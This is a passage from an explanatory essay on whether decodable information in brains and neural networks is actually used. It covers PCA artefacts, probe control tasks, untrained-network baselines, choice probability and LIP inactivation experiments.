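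The sums run over positive and negative gaps, and the sine terms cancel because c(k) = c(−k). The number λ measures how much variation the wave accounts for. In smooth data, nearby moments have similar values, so λ is largest for slow waves, and these become the first components. The start and end of a recording complicate the calculation, but the components still look like waves.

Random walks are an extreme case. Suppose we record many units that each follow an independent random walk, and subtract each unit's average. The first component is then approximately half a cycle of a cosine, which falls smoothly from the start of the recording to the end. The second is approximately a full cycle. In general, component k accounts for about 6/(π²k²) of the variation, or 61% for the first and 15% for the second. An analyst could reasonably conclude that two shared signals dominate the activity,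 even though the units are independent.

These components can match real variables very closely. If an animal walked once along a track at a steady speed while the units did their random walks, the first component would appear to encode the animal's position almost perfectly, because the correlation between a straight line and half a cycle of a cosine is about 0.99 (the sign is arbitrary). Plotting the second component against the first would give a parabola, because cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) − 1. Dyer and Kording warn that such plots often have shapes that seem interpretable.

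More generally, they point out that very different data can have the same principal components. They give three sets of points whose components are identical: a single round cloud, several separate clusters, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. An analyst cannot tell from the components alone which set produced them.

Researchers check for phantom waves with surrogate data, artificial recordings that share the smoothness of the real ones but not the relations between units. One way to make them is to break each unit's activity into waves of different frequencies, shift each wave by a random amount, and add the waves back together. This preserves how much of the activity is slow and how much is fast. Choosing the shifts independently for each unit removes any coordination between units. The researchers then run the same component analysis on the surrogates and compare the results with those from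 the real data, looking at the components' shapes, the variation they account for, and their correlations with the variable.

However, surrogates must reproduce the right features of the data. When Harris used random shifts of this kind to test his unrelated series, he got many more false positives than with the linear shift test. The method forces the end of each series to join its start and adds fast fluctuations that the original did not have. A researcher who suspects drift may do better to simulate series that drift as the recorded ones do.

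If the real components differ clearly from those of good surrogates, the units share some structure that smoothness alone does not produce, though the comparison does not identify that structure. If the components do not differ, the waves are not evidence of a real oscillation in the brain. The brain might still contain one, since a real wave and a phantom one can look alike.

The clock is safe from this objection too. Smoothness favours the slowest waves, while the clock was among the fastest signals on the chip.

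### Components fitted to the variable

Unlike the methods discussed so far, some methods use the variable of interest to choose the components. In demixed principal component analysis, for example, the researcher labels each trial with the stimulus the animal saw and the choice it made. The method averages the trials that share a label and divides the activity into a part that varies with the stimulus, a part that varies with the choice, and so on. It then finds components that reproduce each part as closely as possible from the full activity.

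This is a sensible way to summarise activity in which most neurons respond to a mixture of things. But the method is designed to find a "stimulus component", so finding one is no surprise, and it can find one even in pure noise. Suppose 50 units produce independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and we assign 20 trials to one stimulus and 20 to another. Each unit's two averages will differ by chance, and the difference has a variance of 1/20 + 1/20 = 0.1. Over 50 units, the squared differences add up to about 5. A component that weights the units by these differences will therefore separate the two stimuli by about √5, or 2.2 standard deviations, on these trials, but its expected separation on new trials is zero.

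The control is to assign the labels at random, repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of components, and compare how well the original and random-label analyses separate new trials. A researcher who shuffles the labels only after choosing the components leaves the step that caused the problem out of the control. If the stimuli came in blocks, the random labels should too, or the control can fail for the same reason Meijer's shuffled prices did.

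Like a successful decoder, a component that passes this control shows only that information about the stimulus is present. Researchers need to report separately how much of the activity the component accounts for.

A method can also favour a type of pattern without using any particular variable. For example, jPCA looks for components in which activity rotates, and neuroscientists have used it to study how the brain controls reaching movements. Dyer and Kording cite work by Lebedev and colleagues which showed that jPCA can find rotations even when there are none. Because jPCA uses no labels, randomising labels can't test for this problem, so the researcher needs surrogate data without rotations.

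### Probes that learn the answer

Probes also have access to the variable, and a powerful enough probe can learn things that the network has not worked out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build a large catalogue of the information in language models' internal activity, testing for things like grammatical categories and sentence length. They caution that researchers still need to think about what they can conclude from the presence of information.

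Researchers can train a probe to predict from a network's internal activity whether a word is a noun or a verb. The activity for "table" differs from the activity for "eat", if only because they are different words. If the training data contain both words many times, the probe could learn to label the activity for "table" as "noun" and the activity for "eat" as "verb". Having memorized each word's part of speech, it would do well on new sentences that contain the same words, even if the network does not distinguish nouns from verbs.

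Even a linear probe can produce the match itself. If a network has 1,000 units and its activity patterns for 1,000 words are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the probe can fit any assignment of two labels to those words. In practice, a word's activity pattern also varies with context, which makes fitting the labels harder but not impossible.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model could not have represented the labels, because Hewitt and Liang invented them afterwards. A probe that predicts them on new sentences must therefore have learned which word has which label. They called the difference between accuracy on the real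 task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity". For example, if a probe scored 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, its selectivity would be only five percentage points.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, and found that popular probes were not selective. Considering selectivity could also change which layer seemed most relevant. Probes identified parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer, but probes on the second layer were considerably more selective.

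High selectivity is good evidence that the variable is easy to extract from the activity and that the probe did not just memorise words. When selectivity is low, the network may still represent the variable, because a probe that can memorise words may not have done so on the real task. A high score on that task does not show whether the probe memorised words or extracted the variable from the activity. In either case, the control does not test whether later layers extract the variable.

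### What an untrained network already contains

A control task changes the labels but keeps the network. Researchers can also keep the labels and replace the network with one that has the same structure but random weights. This network has learned nothing, but its activity still depends on its input.

Suppose we choose the weights in the four-unit lamp example at random, so that one unit is 0.3a + 1.1b and another is −0.8a + 0.5b. We can still recover a, the lamp's state, by taking 0.5 times the first unit minus 1.1 times the second and dividing by 1.03. Almost any other weights would work too. A successful probe is therefore evidence that the lamp's state reached the units and was preserved, but not that the system has learned to represent the lamp. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make the same point about brains with their example of decoding pictures from the retina.

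The problem also affects newer methods that do not use labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe another network's activity as a sum of many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers try to describe what the inputs that activate each component have in common. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. When an automated system described the components, those from random models were about as interpretable as those from trained ones. This is probably because the text itself has a lot of structure. A component that is active whenever a particular word appears is easy to interpret, but random weights are enough to produce it.

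The 2025 paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which a dead salmon in a brain scanner appeared to respond to pictures of people, because the analysis did not correct properly for chance.

If a trained network gives a clearly better match than several untrained ones, training has probably made the variable more prominent or easier to extract. This doesn't show that the network uses the variable, because the change could be a side effect of learning something else. If the trained and untrained networks match equally well, the trained network may still use the variable. For example, random weights might preserve the lamp's state as well as trained ones do, but only the trained network might have learned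 to act on it.

Neuroscientists have no untrained brain to compare with. The nearest substitute is to run the same decoder on the stimulus itself, or on activity from an early stage such as the retina. If the decoder works equally well there, its success at a later stage shows only that the information was preserved up to that stage.

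## Why can a system carry information that it does not use?

If a match passes every control, the activity carries information about the variable, but the rest of the system may still not use that information. This can happen even in a system with only two units.

Suppose a system receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and copies each into its own unit. Its internal activity is h = (x1, x2), and its output is y = x1. A linear decoder that gives the first unit a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1 recovers x2 perfectly. But if we set the second unit to zero, or patch in its value from another input, y stays the same, so the system carries information about x2 without using it to produce its output.

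Like the decoder, the output is a weighted sum of the units, with weights of 1 and 0. But an analyst set the decoder's weights to predict x2, so the decoder's success doesn't show that any later part of the system applies similar weights.

Larger systems can carry more unused information. If 1,000 units feed 100 later units, and each later unit takes a weighted sum of their activity, that activity can change in at least 900 independent directions without changing any of the sums. A variable that affects activity only in those directions has no effect on the later units, but a decoder with access to all 1,000 units can recover it.

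### Information left over from the input

In the two-unit system, x2 is present because it arrived with the input and nothing removed it. Brains and artificial networks also receive more information than any one task requires. *Monkey EEG links neuronal color and motion information across species and scales* reports information about both colour and motion in every area of macaque cortex measured, though the amount varied a lot between areas. It would be surprising if every one of these areas needed both, though the finding doesn't show that any of the information is unused.

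With an artificial network, researchers can remove a variable from the task and see whether the network encodes it anyway. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with small networks of a kind that predates today's language models. The networks read two sentences and had to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. For one set of networks, the researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left about 70,000 training pairs. Tense could not help these networks with the task, because it never varied. The researchers trained comparison networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets for the tense of new sentences:

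| How the network combines the words of a sentence | Probe accuracy, ordinary training | Probe accuracy, past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up a vector (a list of numbers) for each word | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Reads word by word, averages its states | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Reads word by word, takes the maximum of each unit | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Reads word by word, keeps its final state | 80.4% | 78.4% |

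Guessing would give 50%. The results were similar for predicting whether the subject or the object of a sentence was singular or plural. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that determined the answer in training did not appear in the test sentences.

Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors the networks started with, which other researchers had trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, and trained on the full set of ordinary pairs, probe accuracy for the simplest network fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. Among networks that started with random vectors, the simplest one reached about 61% whether or not its training task involved tense.

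They also built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, so it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect c well above chance. Smaller networks encoded c less well but were about as accurate on the task, so the larger ones may have kept it partly because they had spare capacity.

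These experiments undermine probing as a way to find out what a network's task requires, but they are weaker evidence that the encoding of tense has no effect. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond to a present-tense sentence in some accidental way. The researchers did not alter the encoding to see whether the networks' answers changed.

### Variables that vary together

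A decoder can recover x2 even without the second unit. Suppose x1 and x2 each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.8. An analyst records only the first unit, h1 = x1. The best linear prediction of x2 is then 0.8 × h1, and the variance of its errors is

Var(x2 − 0.8x1) = 1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.8² = 0.36.

The prediction therefore accounts for 64% of the variance in x2 (R² = 0.64). This is true of the recording and will hold for new data of the same kind. But the unit only copies x1, so changing x2 while x1 stays the same changes neither the unit nor the output. The output also correlates with x2 at 0.8, so the system's behaviour appears to follow a variable it does not use. Erasing everything that predicts x2 would also damage the output, making x2 look necessary.

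The remedy is to test the decoder on inputs where the two variables are independent. The variance of the errors is then 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, and R² falls from 0.64 to −0.64, so the decoder does worse than always guessing the average.

Researchers can do this only if they know which variables to separate. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to tell from brain activity whether a person is looking at a living or a non-living thing. After she dies and her notes are lost, a colleague finds the data and the pictures, notices that the pictures show either small or large things, and trains a classifier to tell small from large. It does as well as the first because all the living things in the pictures are small. The same patterns of activity seem to represent "living" in one analysis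 and "small" in the other.

A third neuroscientist could show people large living things and small non-living ones, but Gessell and colleagues argue that some other category will always fit her data equally well. That is true in principle of any experiment, and a researcher who rules out the most likely alternatives still learns something. A more serious problem is that researchers can overlook the alternatives for years. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues reported distinct patterns of activity for objects such as bottles, shoes and houses in a region on the underside of the brain. About a decade later, other researchers found that activity in the same region also varied with an object's real size and whether it was animate.

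Even if a decoder can tell new cats from new dogs, we still don't know which features it relies on. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that it could use the shape of the ears or the shape of the eyes, and they suggest testing it on artificial images that contain only some of these features. Similarly, in the macaque recordings, the patterns for different directions of motion in two later visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, suggested that these areas responded to orientation and not to direction. A decoder could predict direction there better than chance just by distinguishing vertical from horizontal motion.

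### Information that later stages cannot read

Information can also be in a format that the next stage cannot use. Suppose a message consists of +1s and −1s, and the sender encrypts it by multiplying each one by a random +1 or −1 from a key. Unit h1 carries the key and unit h2 carries the encrypted message. Multiplying h1 by h2 gives the original message, because the key cancels out. But every weighted sum of h1 and h2 has zero correlation with the message, so a later unit that only adds its inputs can't use the message, even though h1 and h2 together contain all of it.

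*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) argues that a signal is information only to a receiver that can decode it. One of its examples is encryption. Another is a thermostat that sends current along a wire to a heater. In one design, the heater is on whenever current flows. In another, each pulse of current switches the heater from off to on or from on to off. Someone who measured only the current could not tell which design was in use, and so could not tell how the heater would respond to it.

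De-Wit and colleagues argue that neuroscientists who decode brain activity usually treat themselves as the receiver of the signals, when they should ask what the rest of the brain can receive. This matters particularly for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A decoder may combine voxels from all of the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to process visual input. But V2, the next area, takes its input from V1 in small patches, so it is doubtful that any neuron in V2 could combine the signals that the decoder combines, though neurons at later stages might.

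The layout of V1 is another case. Neurons that respond to neighbouring points on the retina are themselves neighbours in V1, so an observer can work out where an object is from where the activity is. But a neuron elsewhere in the brain that receives signals from V1 neurons has no obvious way to detect how close together those neurons are. The researchers describe several patients who have intact maps in V1 but poor spatial vision. One of them, DF, is severely impaired at judging where objects are relative to one another. These cases show that an intact map isn't enough for good spatial judgement. Healthy brains may still use the map, because the patients' problem may lie at a later stage that normally uses it.

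These authors distinguish "potential" from "actual" information, which corresponds closely to the distinction between information that is present and information that is used. One of their proposals for telling the two apart is to record from V1 and from a receiving area, such as MT, which is specialised for motion. Researchers could then test whether a classifier's output from V1 predicts what happens next in MT better than V1's overall level of activity does. This is a better test than decoding from V1 alone because it includes a plausible receiver. But both areas could be responding to a third, and the authors say that statistical models of connections do not directly measure the transfer of information.

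### The decoder's dictum

The decoder's dictum, which infers representation from decodability, got its name from Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of the information it carries, so the dictum is partly a claim about use. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows:

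1. Successful decoding shows that the activity contains information about the experimental conditions.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, there must be some way to decode it from their activity.
3. A state represents a variable when it carries information about it in a format that suits its role in the system.
4. Linear classifiers are similar enough to the brain's own way of decoding its activity to stand in for it.
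5. Therefore, if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of activity, this is good evidence that the pattern represents it.

The first premise is true once researchers have ruled out the artefacts discussed in the previous section. The second premise is that represented information can be decoded, and the converse doesn't follow. The third shows why format matters. The retina contains everything the visual system can act on, but not in a form that a later neuron can easily use to guide action. Showing that a decoder can find the information therefore isn't enough, and the fourth premise is needed to show that the brain could read it too.

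The fourth premise is plausible because a neuron roughly adds up weighted inputs, as a linear classifier does. Supporters of decoding do not make the same claim for more flexible, nonlinear classifiers. Kamitani and Tong, who decoded the orientation of striped patterns from V1 in 2005, warned that results from nonlinear methods could reflect the analysis instead of the neurons. Similarly, *Pareto Probing* (2020) notes that researchers who study artificial networks prefer simple probes because a complex probe may learn the task itself.

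Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" as well. Training finds whichever weighted sum separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses that information. In the two-unit system, a linear decoder with weights of 0 and 1 is just as simple as the output, but it reads the unit that the output doesn't use.

Their first example is Kamitani and Tong's decoding of orientation from V1. V1 neurons that prefer similar orientations cluster in columns, and the voxels in a typical scan are larger than the columns. A voxel 3 millimetres across contains roughly 40,000 neurons, so researchers had expected it to respond about equally to every orientation. Decoding may work anyway because voxels happen to contain slightly more neurons of one preference than another, because there is a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or because the classifier relies on responses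 to the edges of the stimulus. V1 does represent orientation, so a researcher who relied on the dictum would reach the right conclusion, but perhaps from activity that has little to do with how V1 represents it. Similarly, the usual inference gave the right answer about the processor's clock, but the correlation did not justify it.

Motion is a harder case for the dictum. Most neurons in V5/MT+, the human motion area, respond to the direction of motion. Fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion, and V1 has no columns for direction. Yet Seymour and colleagues, whose 2009 results Ritchie and colleagues cite, reported classification accuracies of 86% in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. They drew no strong conclusion from this, because the two areas may be organised differently.

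The likely reasons that motion direction is easier to decode from V1, V2 and V3 than from V5/MT+ have little to do with which area processes motion. *Decoding the direction of imagined visual motion* discusses research that found responses in V1, V2 and V3 to be biased towards motion that heads inward from the edge of the display. If voxels near the left edge respond more to rightward motion and those near the right edge respond more to leftward motion, a classifier can recover the direction by comparing the two sides. V5/MT+ doesn't show this bias. Its neighbouring columns may also prefer opposite directions, in which case a voxel that covers both would respond about equally to either.

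This result refutes the idea that the area where a variable is decoded best is the one most involved in processing it. It is weaker evidence against the dictum itself, since some V1 neurons are sensitive to motion and may well represent it. Weak or failed decoding is no more reliable. In macaques, Dubois and colleagues could not decode face identity from fMRI in areas where individual neurons clearly distinguished between faces.

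Examining the decoder's weights doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose one voxel contains a signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so it gives a large weight to a voxel with no information about the signal. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against reading such weights as a map of where the information is. Gessell and colleagues describe simulations by Anderson and Oates in which almost any voxel could end up among the "most informative".

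Some of these problems are specific to fMRI. No neuron receives a voxel as its input, but in an artificial network, a researcher can give the probe exactly the activity that the next layer receives. The next layer usually begins by computing weighted sums, so a linear probe resembles the network's own read-out. The objection about greed still applies, though, because the probe performs the same type of operation with different weights.

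### How much can linear decoding support?

Defenders of linear decoding start from the narrower claim that a later neuron could read the information in one step, which is what Kriegeskorte and Douglas mean by "explicit" information. Linear decoding therefore tells us about the information's format. In the retina, for example, the patterns for cats and dogs are so entangled that no weighted sum separates them well. If a linear decoder fails on new images of cats and dogs at an early stage and succeeds at a later one, the stages in between have made the category easier to read. That is better evidence of use than decoding at the later stage alone, because passing on the input would not have had this effect. It isn't conclusive, because a large random network can also make some categories easier to separate. Kriegeskorte and Douglas themselves say that decoding reveals the products of the brain's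 computation and not the process.

Neural activity can carry much finer information than an animal uses. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once while mice looked at images at different angles. A single neuron's response to the same image varied widely, but they used linear regression to combine thousands of neurons into much less noisy "super-neurons", which could tell 45 degrees from 46 on 95% of test trials. They estimated that the activity could reliably distinguish angles as little as 0.35 degrees apart in V1 and 0.37 degrees apart in later visual areas. In another laboratory's behavioural experiments, mice could only distinguish angles about 29 degrees apart.

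The information was in a simple format, since the decoder needed only a weighted sum, and it was not confined to V1, the first stage, since later areas had almost the same precision. If the mice had used all of it to make their choices, they should have been able to detect much smaller differences in angle. This is good evidence that they did not use the finest information for that task, even though nobody altered the activity. The mice could still distinguish large differences, so the same neurons may carry coarse information that the animal uses and fine information that it doesn't. Stringer and colleagues add that the mice might use the fine information for some other computation.

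The size of the gap is less certain. Janelia Research Campus' *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021) notes that several other recent studies had found the precision of neurons to be closer to that of behaviour. Marius Pachitariu, who co-led the project, suspects that those studies recorded too few neurons to measure such small differences. The behavioural figure also depends on the task. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* reports thresholds of about 46 to 50 degrees, which would make the gap larger.

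*A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* (Sriram, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that stimuli at the limit of what mice can perceive produced very sparse and unreliable responses in V1, so V1 itself may partly limit discrimination under difficult conditions. The *Broadband* study also found that mice were best at discriminating stimuli with a wide range of orientations, which were also easier to distinguish from V1 activity. This fits the view that some of the information in V1 matters to behaviour, though mice may still leave much of V1's precision unused.

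None of these cases refutes the dictum outright, because it claims only that decodability is strong evidence, not that it is proof. How strong the evidence is depends on how often unused information is decodable:

odds of use after decoding = odds of use before × P(decodable if used) / P(decodable if unused).

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that an area uses a variable, and that a decoder would succeed 95% of the time if the area uses it. If a decoder would also succeed for 60% of unused variables, success raises the probability of use only to 61%. If it would succeed for just 10% of unused variables, success raises the probability to 90%.

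Nobody has measured these rates for the brain, but the evidence suggests that the first case is more realistic for obvious features of the input. Colour and motion were decodable in every area of macaque cortex that the researchers measured, and all three grammatical properties in the sentence experiments were decodable in networks that did not need them. Decodability may be stronger evidence of use when the variable is not easily available in the input and the system has to compute it. Even then, the area under study may only receive the result from another area.

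Another defence is that decoding can add to a case that also rests on other evidence. Ritchie and colleagues accept this, and favour models that link the structure of brain activity to people's judgements and reaction times. In the formula, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds again. A second decoder trained on the same recording adds little, because whatever distorted the first result will probably distort the second. Recordings from single neurons are more useful, since they do not depend on how voxels sample the tissue. The case for V5/MT+ as a motion area rests largely on evidence of this kind, and would still be strong if the decoder had performed at chance there.

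## Does the brain use the activity that tracks its decisions?

If an animal relies on a brain region for a task, it should do worse when the region carries the relevant information less clearly. Researchers can check this without altering the brain by comparing what they decode from the region's activity with what the animal or person does.

In *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) compared the human retinotopic cortex, a set of early visual areas laid out as maps of the retina, with the lateral occipital cortex, a later region that responds to objects. Activity patterns in both regions contained information about an object's category, but only in the lateral occipital cortex was that information stronger on trials that people got right than on trials they got wrong. Someone who relied on the decoder's dictum would have drawn the same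 conclusion about both regions. The brain does use the retinotopic areas, which pass visual input on to later regions, but people's answers do not seem to have depended on the category pattern that the researchers found there.

*Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson, 2018) used reaction times instead of errors. A linear classifier divides patterns of activity with a flat boundary, so that most patterns for animate objects fall on one side and most for inanimate objects on the other. If the brain applies a similar boundary, a picture whose pattern lies far from it should be easy to categorise, so people should respond to it quickly.

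To test this, they used scans of 15 people in each of two experiments, who looked at 92 or 118 pictures of objects while doing an unrelated task. For each way of sorting the pictures, 50 other people categorised them online as fast as they could. The researchers then trained a classifier on the small cluster of voxels around each point in the brain, and checked whether a picture's distance from the boundary predicted its reaction time:

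| What the classifier separated | Voxels where decoding succeeded | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate and inanimate (experiment 1) | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate and inanimate (experiment 2) | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Faces and bodies | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Humans and animals | 4,863 | 0 for either |
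| Food and other objects | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for other objects |

In the areas that process what an object is, the proportion of voxels that predicted reaction times for animate objects increased from early to late stages. We would expect this if later stages put the category into a form that the brain can act on.

The gap between the last two columns probably exaggerates how much information goes unused. A correlation across a few dozen pictures is noisy (only 27 of the objects in the second experiment were animate), so a real relation could easily fail to reach significance. The brain may also use the information in another task, or combine it over a larger area than the classifier did. But a correlation doesn't prove that the brain uses the information. Large or colourful objects, for example, might be quick to recognise and also produce distinctive activity in a region that has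 no part in recognising them. Grootswagers and colleagues therefore claim only that the information is in a suitable format for the brain to use, and leave whether the brain does use it to experiments that interfere with the brain.

### Neurons that predict choices

When a monkey sees the same ambiguous display many times, its choices vary, and so does the firing of individual neurons in its brain. Choice probability measures how closely a neuron's firing varies with the monkey's choices. It is the probability that the neuron fires more on a random trial where the monkey picks the neuron's preferred option than on a random trial where it picks the other option.

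Suppose a neuron prefers rightward motion. It fires 5, 7 and 9 times on three trials when the monkey chooses right, and 4, 6 and 8 times on three trials when it chooses left. Of the nine ways to pair a right trial with a left one, the right trial has more spikes in six, so the choice probability is 6/9, or about 0.67. A neuron unrelated to the choice would average 0.5.

The stimulus is the same every time, so differences in it cannot explain this relation. That leaves three explanations. Random variation in the neuron's firing may affect the decision. Or the animal may decide based on activity elsewhere in the brain, which then feeds back to the neuron. Or something else, such as a recent reward or a planned movement, may influence both the firing and the decision.

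Weak feedback is enough to produce a high choice probability. Suppose a neuron has no influence on the decision, but feedback raises its firing by d standard deviations whenever the choice matches its preference. If its firing follows a normal distribution, then

choice probability = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A d of 0.74 gives a choice probability of 0.70, which is high for a single neuron.

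*Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* (2017) describes a case of this kind in monkeys judging their own movement. Neurons in areas MSTd and VIP had similar tuning curves, but the tuning mostly reflected sensory input in MSTd and the animal's choice in VIP. A VIP neuron's response to the stimulus also did not predict its choice signal. That would be surprising if the signal arose because later areas used each neuron's firing as evidence for the stimulus that neuron responds to most strongly.

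### Silencing two areas with opposite results

Neuroscientists have studied the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of parietal cortex, for decades as a possible site of decisions. Its neurons fire before a monkey looks towards a particular place. In the usual experiment, the monkey judges which way a noisy pattern is moving and reports its answer by looking at one of two targets. If one target is at a neuron's preferred place, the neuron's firing climbs as evidence for that target builds up and declines when the evidence favours the other. Stronger motion makes the change steeper. LIP therefore seems to keep a running total of the evidence.

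This match holds up well. Averaging over many trials can produce a smooth climb that doesn't occur in any single trial, so Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, recorded from 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once. On single trials, the combined activity of neurons that preferred the same target wandered up and down, as a running total of noisy evidence should. A 0.1-second pulse of extra motion also affected LIP activity for several tenths of a second, as it would if the neurons were adding it to a total.

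Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested whether monkeys need this activity. They compared LIP with the motion area MT. Two macaques watched 19 small striped patches for just over a second. In each of seven short pulses, some of the patches drifted together while the others flickered, and the monkey earned a reward for reporting the overall direction.

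Choice probability averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. Timing may account for some of this difference. According to the methods section, the researchers counted MT spikes during the motion but LIP spikes in a 400-millisecond period that ended just before the eye movement, when the monkey may already have decided.

They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons but spares nerve fibres passing through the area. The doses ranged from 40 to 80 micrograms and averaged 56, at the high end of what earlier researchers had used. In every session, they used electrodes a millimetre from the injection to confirm that the neurons had stopped responding, and they estimated that the effect extended about 2.5 millimetres in every direction. When they silenced MT, they showed the motion in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered, and when they silenced LIP, they placed one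 of the two targets in the part those neurons covered.

To measure the effect on behaviour, they fitted a curve to the monkeys' choices:

P(choosing the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(x − α))).

Here x is the strength of motion towards that target, β is the monkey's sensitivity to motion, and α is its bias. A lower β makes the curve flatter, because choices depend less on the motion. A change in α shifts the whole curve towards one target.

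| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity | −68.5% | −3.7% (not significant) |

For example, a monkey with a sensitivity of 2 and no bias would choose correctly 88% of the time when x is 1. Losing 68.5% of its sensitivity would reduce its accuracy to 65%, but losing 3.7% would reduce it only to 87%. Silencing LIP did not measurably change the monkeys' bias either.

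In three sessions with MT silenced, Katz and colleagues moved the motion outside the affected part of the visual field. The monkeys' performance recovered, so the drug had not simply made them drowsy or inattentive. With LIP silenced, the researchers used a second task to check that the drug had some effect on behaviour. Monkeys free to look at either of two remembered targets chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side landed slightly further from the target.

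If another area had taken over from LIP, performance might have dropped and then recovered, but the researchers found no sign of this within a session or over many sessions. In six further sessions they put both targets on the affected side, to make it harder for LIP in the other hemisphere to compensate, and again found no clear change. They concluded that decision-related activity in LIP is not critical for these judgements and may result from feedback or long training. But they left open whether LIP contributes alongside other areas that can support the judgements without it.

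This result is strong evidence against a large, irreplaceable role for the silenced part of LIP in this task. Based on the reported test statistic, the data are hard to reconcile with a loss of sensitivity of more than about 10%. The result is weaker evidence that the intact brain does not use LIP at all.

### A deficit that fades

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues suspected that other parts of the brain were making up for the loss of LIP (*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, 2022). They silenced LIP in one hemisphere of four monkeys and followed each animal's choices from the first trials onwards. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

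The researchers first mapped the neurons in LIP that kept firing while a monkey remembered where to look, then tried to silence as many of them as possible. Three monkeys received muscimol, typically 160 micrograms per session, nearly three times the average dose in the earlier experiment. In the fourth monkey, a virus had made LIP neurons produce a receptor that suppressed their firing when the animal received the drug clozapine.

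In the first 100 trials after the first muscimol injection, or after a high dose of clozapine, every monkey chose the target on the affected side less often than before. The bias then faded and had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. Recordings showed that the neurons were still silent when the bias had gone. The drug also continued to affect behaviour outside the task. When the researchers offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side at the end of a session, they still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side.

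The analysis probably makes the recovery within sessions look somewhat larger than it was, because it included only sessions with a significant bias in the first 100 trials. A bias that is partly due to chance tends to shrink afterwards even if nothing has changed. This selection does not affect the decline from one session to the next.

These results make a null result much harder to interpret. A researcher who averages over a long session, or tests an animal that has already had several injections, could miss a deficit that was clear at the start. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that an area may normally play a causal role even if silencing it has no effect, since "causation does not imply necessity".

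Compensation over hundreds of trials does not fully explain the earlier null result, though. Katz and colleagues tracked performance through each session and found no early bias that later faded. In 13 of the 21 LIP sessions, they tested the monkeys while the drug was going in. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest another explanation: the smaller injections left many of the relevant neurons active, which weakened the effect and let these neurons take over more quickly. In one of their own sessions, they injected 8 microlitres of muscimol instead of the usual 20 and found no effect on behaviour. Katz and colleagues used a similar amount, 7.4 microlitres on average. This result fits the explanation, but it came from that monkey's fourth session, when the monkey may already have learned to compensate.

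They also suggest that the conspicuous moving patches in the earlier experiment may have discouraged the monkeys from accumulating evidence over time, which would have left little reason to expect LIP to matter. This is less convincing, because Katz and colleagues had chosen a narrow range of motion strengths to encourage accumulation, and they also found no disruption in two sessions with moving dots.

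The bias shows that LIP influences choices, but it is less clear that it does so through the running total of evidence. Silencing LIP had an inconsistent effect on sensitivity, and a monkey that neglected one side of space for any reason would also choose that side less. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that silencing one hemisphere should mainly cause a bias, because LIP in the other hemisphere also represents the evidence for and against both options. They also found no significant problem with eye movements to the affected side, so the bias was not simply difficulty in moving the eyes. But silencing LIP removed the running total along with everything else its neurons carry, so the experiment could not isolate the running total's effect on choices.

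### Two copies of the same information

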